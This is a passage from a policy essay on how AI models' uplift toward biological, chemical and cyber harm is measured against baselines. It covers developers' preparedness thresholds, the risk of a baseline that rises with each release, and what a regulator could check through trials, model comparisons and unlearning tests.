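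Comparing with no tools counts information from any public library as the model's contribution, though hardly any real adversary lacks access to that information. Trials usually compare with internet access, as both biology studies did. Comparing with a filtered version of the model, as the unlearning literature does, isolates the effect of the documents that the developer could have left out. Comparing with an existing model measures what the new release adds to what is already available.

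Dalenius's goal, read literally, requires the last of these, because an adversary's auxiliary information includes anything rival models can supply. A second model that teaches a procedure adds nothing if a first model that teaches it is freely available. One of the main disagreements about regulating these systems is whether this excuses the second developer.

### The comparisons in developers' thresholds

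AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the thresholds that OpenAI adopted in April 2025, which state what a model's help is compared with. A model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". For AI research, the comparison is with what OpenAI's own researchers could do in 2024. The threshold for cyber-attacks has no date and depends on whether the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks.

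Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that crosses the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model that crosses the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. These thresholds were still in use in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be "Critical" for cyber-security.

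In the 2025 statements that O'Brien and colleagues quote, Anthropic and Google describe similar concerns but give less detail about the comparison. Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly assist people "with basic STEM backgrounds" in making or using such weapons. Google warned that a revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach the company's critical level for harmful help to novices. These statements identify who would benefit, but how much help "significantly assist" means is unclear without knowing what those people would otherwise have used. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic ran trials with novices for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and that notable uplift in the later trials contributed to the stricter protections. Such trials had been very small, with 8 to 10 participants.

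### A baseline that rises

If each new model only has to be about as safe as the models already available, the standard weakens with every release. If each model may raise a novice's chance of success by up to a tenth over the best existing one, a 5 per cent chance could reach 13 per cent after ten releases and 34 per cent after twenty, without any developer breaking the rule. Differential privacy weakens in the same way for large groups.

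Trials would not detect this in advance. A trial would need about 31,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 5.5 per cent. Each developer could run an honest study, find no significant difference between its new model and the previous one, and release the new model.

Developers can reasonably reply that if a dangerous capability is already available to everyone, keeping one more model back protects nobody and denies its benefits to honest users. This is hard to fault for a single decision, but it depends on whether the existing model is really available to the people concerned and will stay available. A company can watch for misuse of a model that it runs on its own computers, and can change or withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. If the baseline counted only downloadable models, it would rise more slowly, and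 developers could not use a rival's well-guarded chatbot to justify publishing the weights of an equally capable model.

Another reply is to fix the date of the comparison, as OpenAI does. Against the tools of 2021, small gains accumulate, and the twentieth model in the example is seven times the baseline, regardless of how the nineteenth performed. But after some years nearly every good model may exceed the threshold. Exceeding it would still mean that safeguards are needed, but it would not help to decide which models need more of them. A regulator could use the fixed comparison to decide whether safeguards are necessary and the current one to decide how urgent a particular release is.

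According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would also consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets conditions. The rival must have released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, say publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective, presumably than the rival's.

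These conditions usefully rule out a silent change. But the judgement about overall risk still uses the world after the rival's release as its baseline, so it has the same weakness as any rising baseline. If several companies made the same promise, the least careful one would in effect set the baseline for the others.

### What a regulator could check

A trial that compares people using AI models with people using only the internet gives the most direct evidence of harm, and an outsider can audit it. Hong and colleagues registered their design in advance, published the rules for success and blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network. Only four of the 76 people in that group admitted using AI for help with the study. But such trials are slow. The sessions lasted eight weeks, the report appeared six months later, and two of the companies released new models before the sessions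 ended. A regulator who waited for such a trial would usually get evidence about an older model than the one being judged.

Experiments can't exactly reproduce OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, because nobody can give a control group that year's internet. Blocking AI tools comes close, but the control group can still read everything published since, including pages written with a model's help. The group therefore probably does slightly too well, which makes the measured uplift slightly too small. A regulator could ask the developer to state which sites and tools it allowed, and apply the same list from one model to the next.

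Comparing a new model with existing ones is much cheaper, since a regulator can put the same questions to both without recruiting anyone. The regulator would need to publish a list of the existing models that count and a date on which the list closes. It should also test each model without the safeguards that a determined user could remove, or a new model might look no more dangerous than an old one only because it refuses more often. The results would show how much the models know relative to each other, but not how much of that knowledge people can use. The two biology studies suggest that the difference between what a model knows and what people can use can be large.

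A regulator that wants to compare a model with a filtered version depends on the developer to train one. Filtering is cheap, but the second training run costs about as much as the first, and few companies would pay for one for their largest models. A developer might instead train a smaller pair. O'Brien and colleagues have published small models trained with and without filtering so that others can study them. These models have 6.9 billion parameters and are less capable than others of their size. It is an open question whether the results would hold for much larger models.

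If the developer claims only that the knowledge is absent from the weights, a regulator can test the claim without a reference model or a trial. It can repeat Deeb and Roger's test with facts it chooses, training the model further on some of them and checking whether the model recovers the others. The regulator should keep the questions secret so that the developer can't prepare for them. If the model recovers the facts, the claim is false. Otherwise, the developer has passed a harder test than the usual benchmark, but the regulator still has to ask what an adversary who has a few pieces of the knowledge could do.

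The law already gives regulators some documents to start from, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. OpenAI wrote it to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. A regulator can compare a developer's conduct with a published threshold only if the threshold specifies the people, the task and the alternative to using the model. "Relative to tools available in 2021" is specific enough to argue about, while a promise not to provide significant assistance lets the developer choose the comparison after seeing the results.
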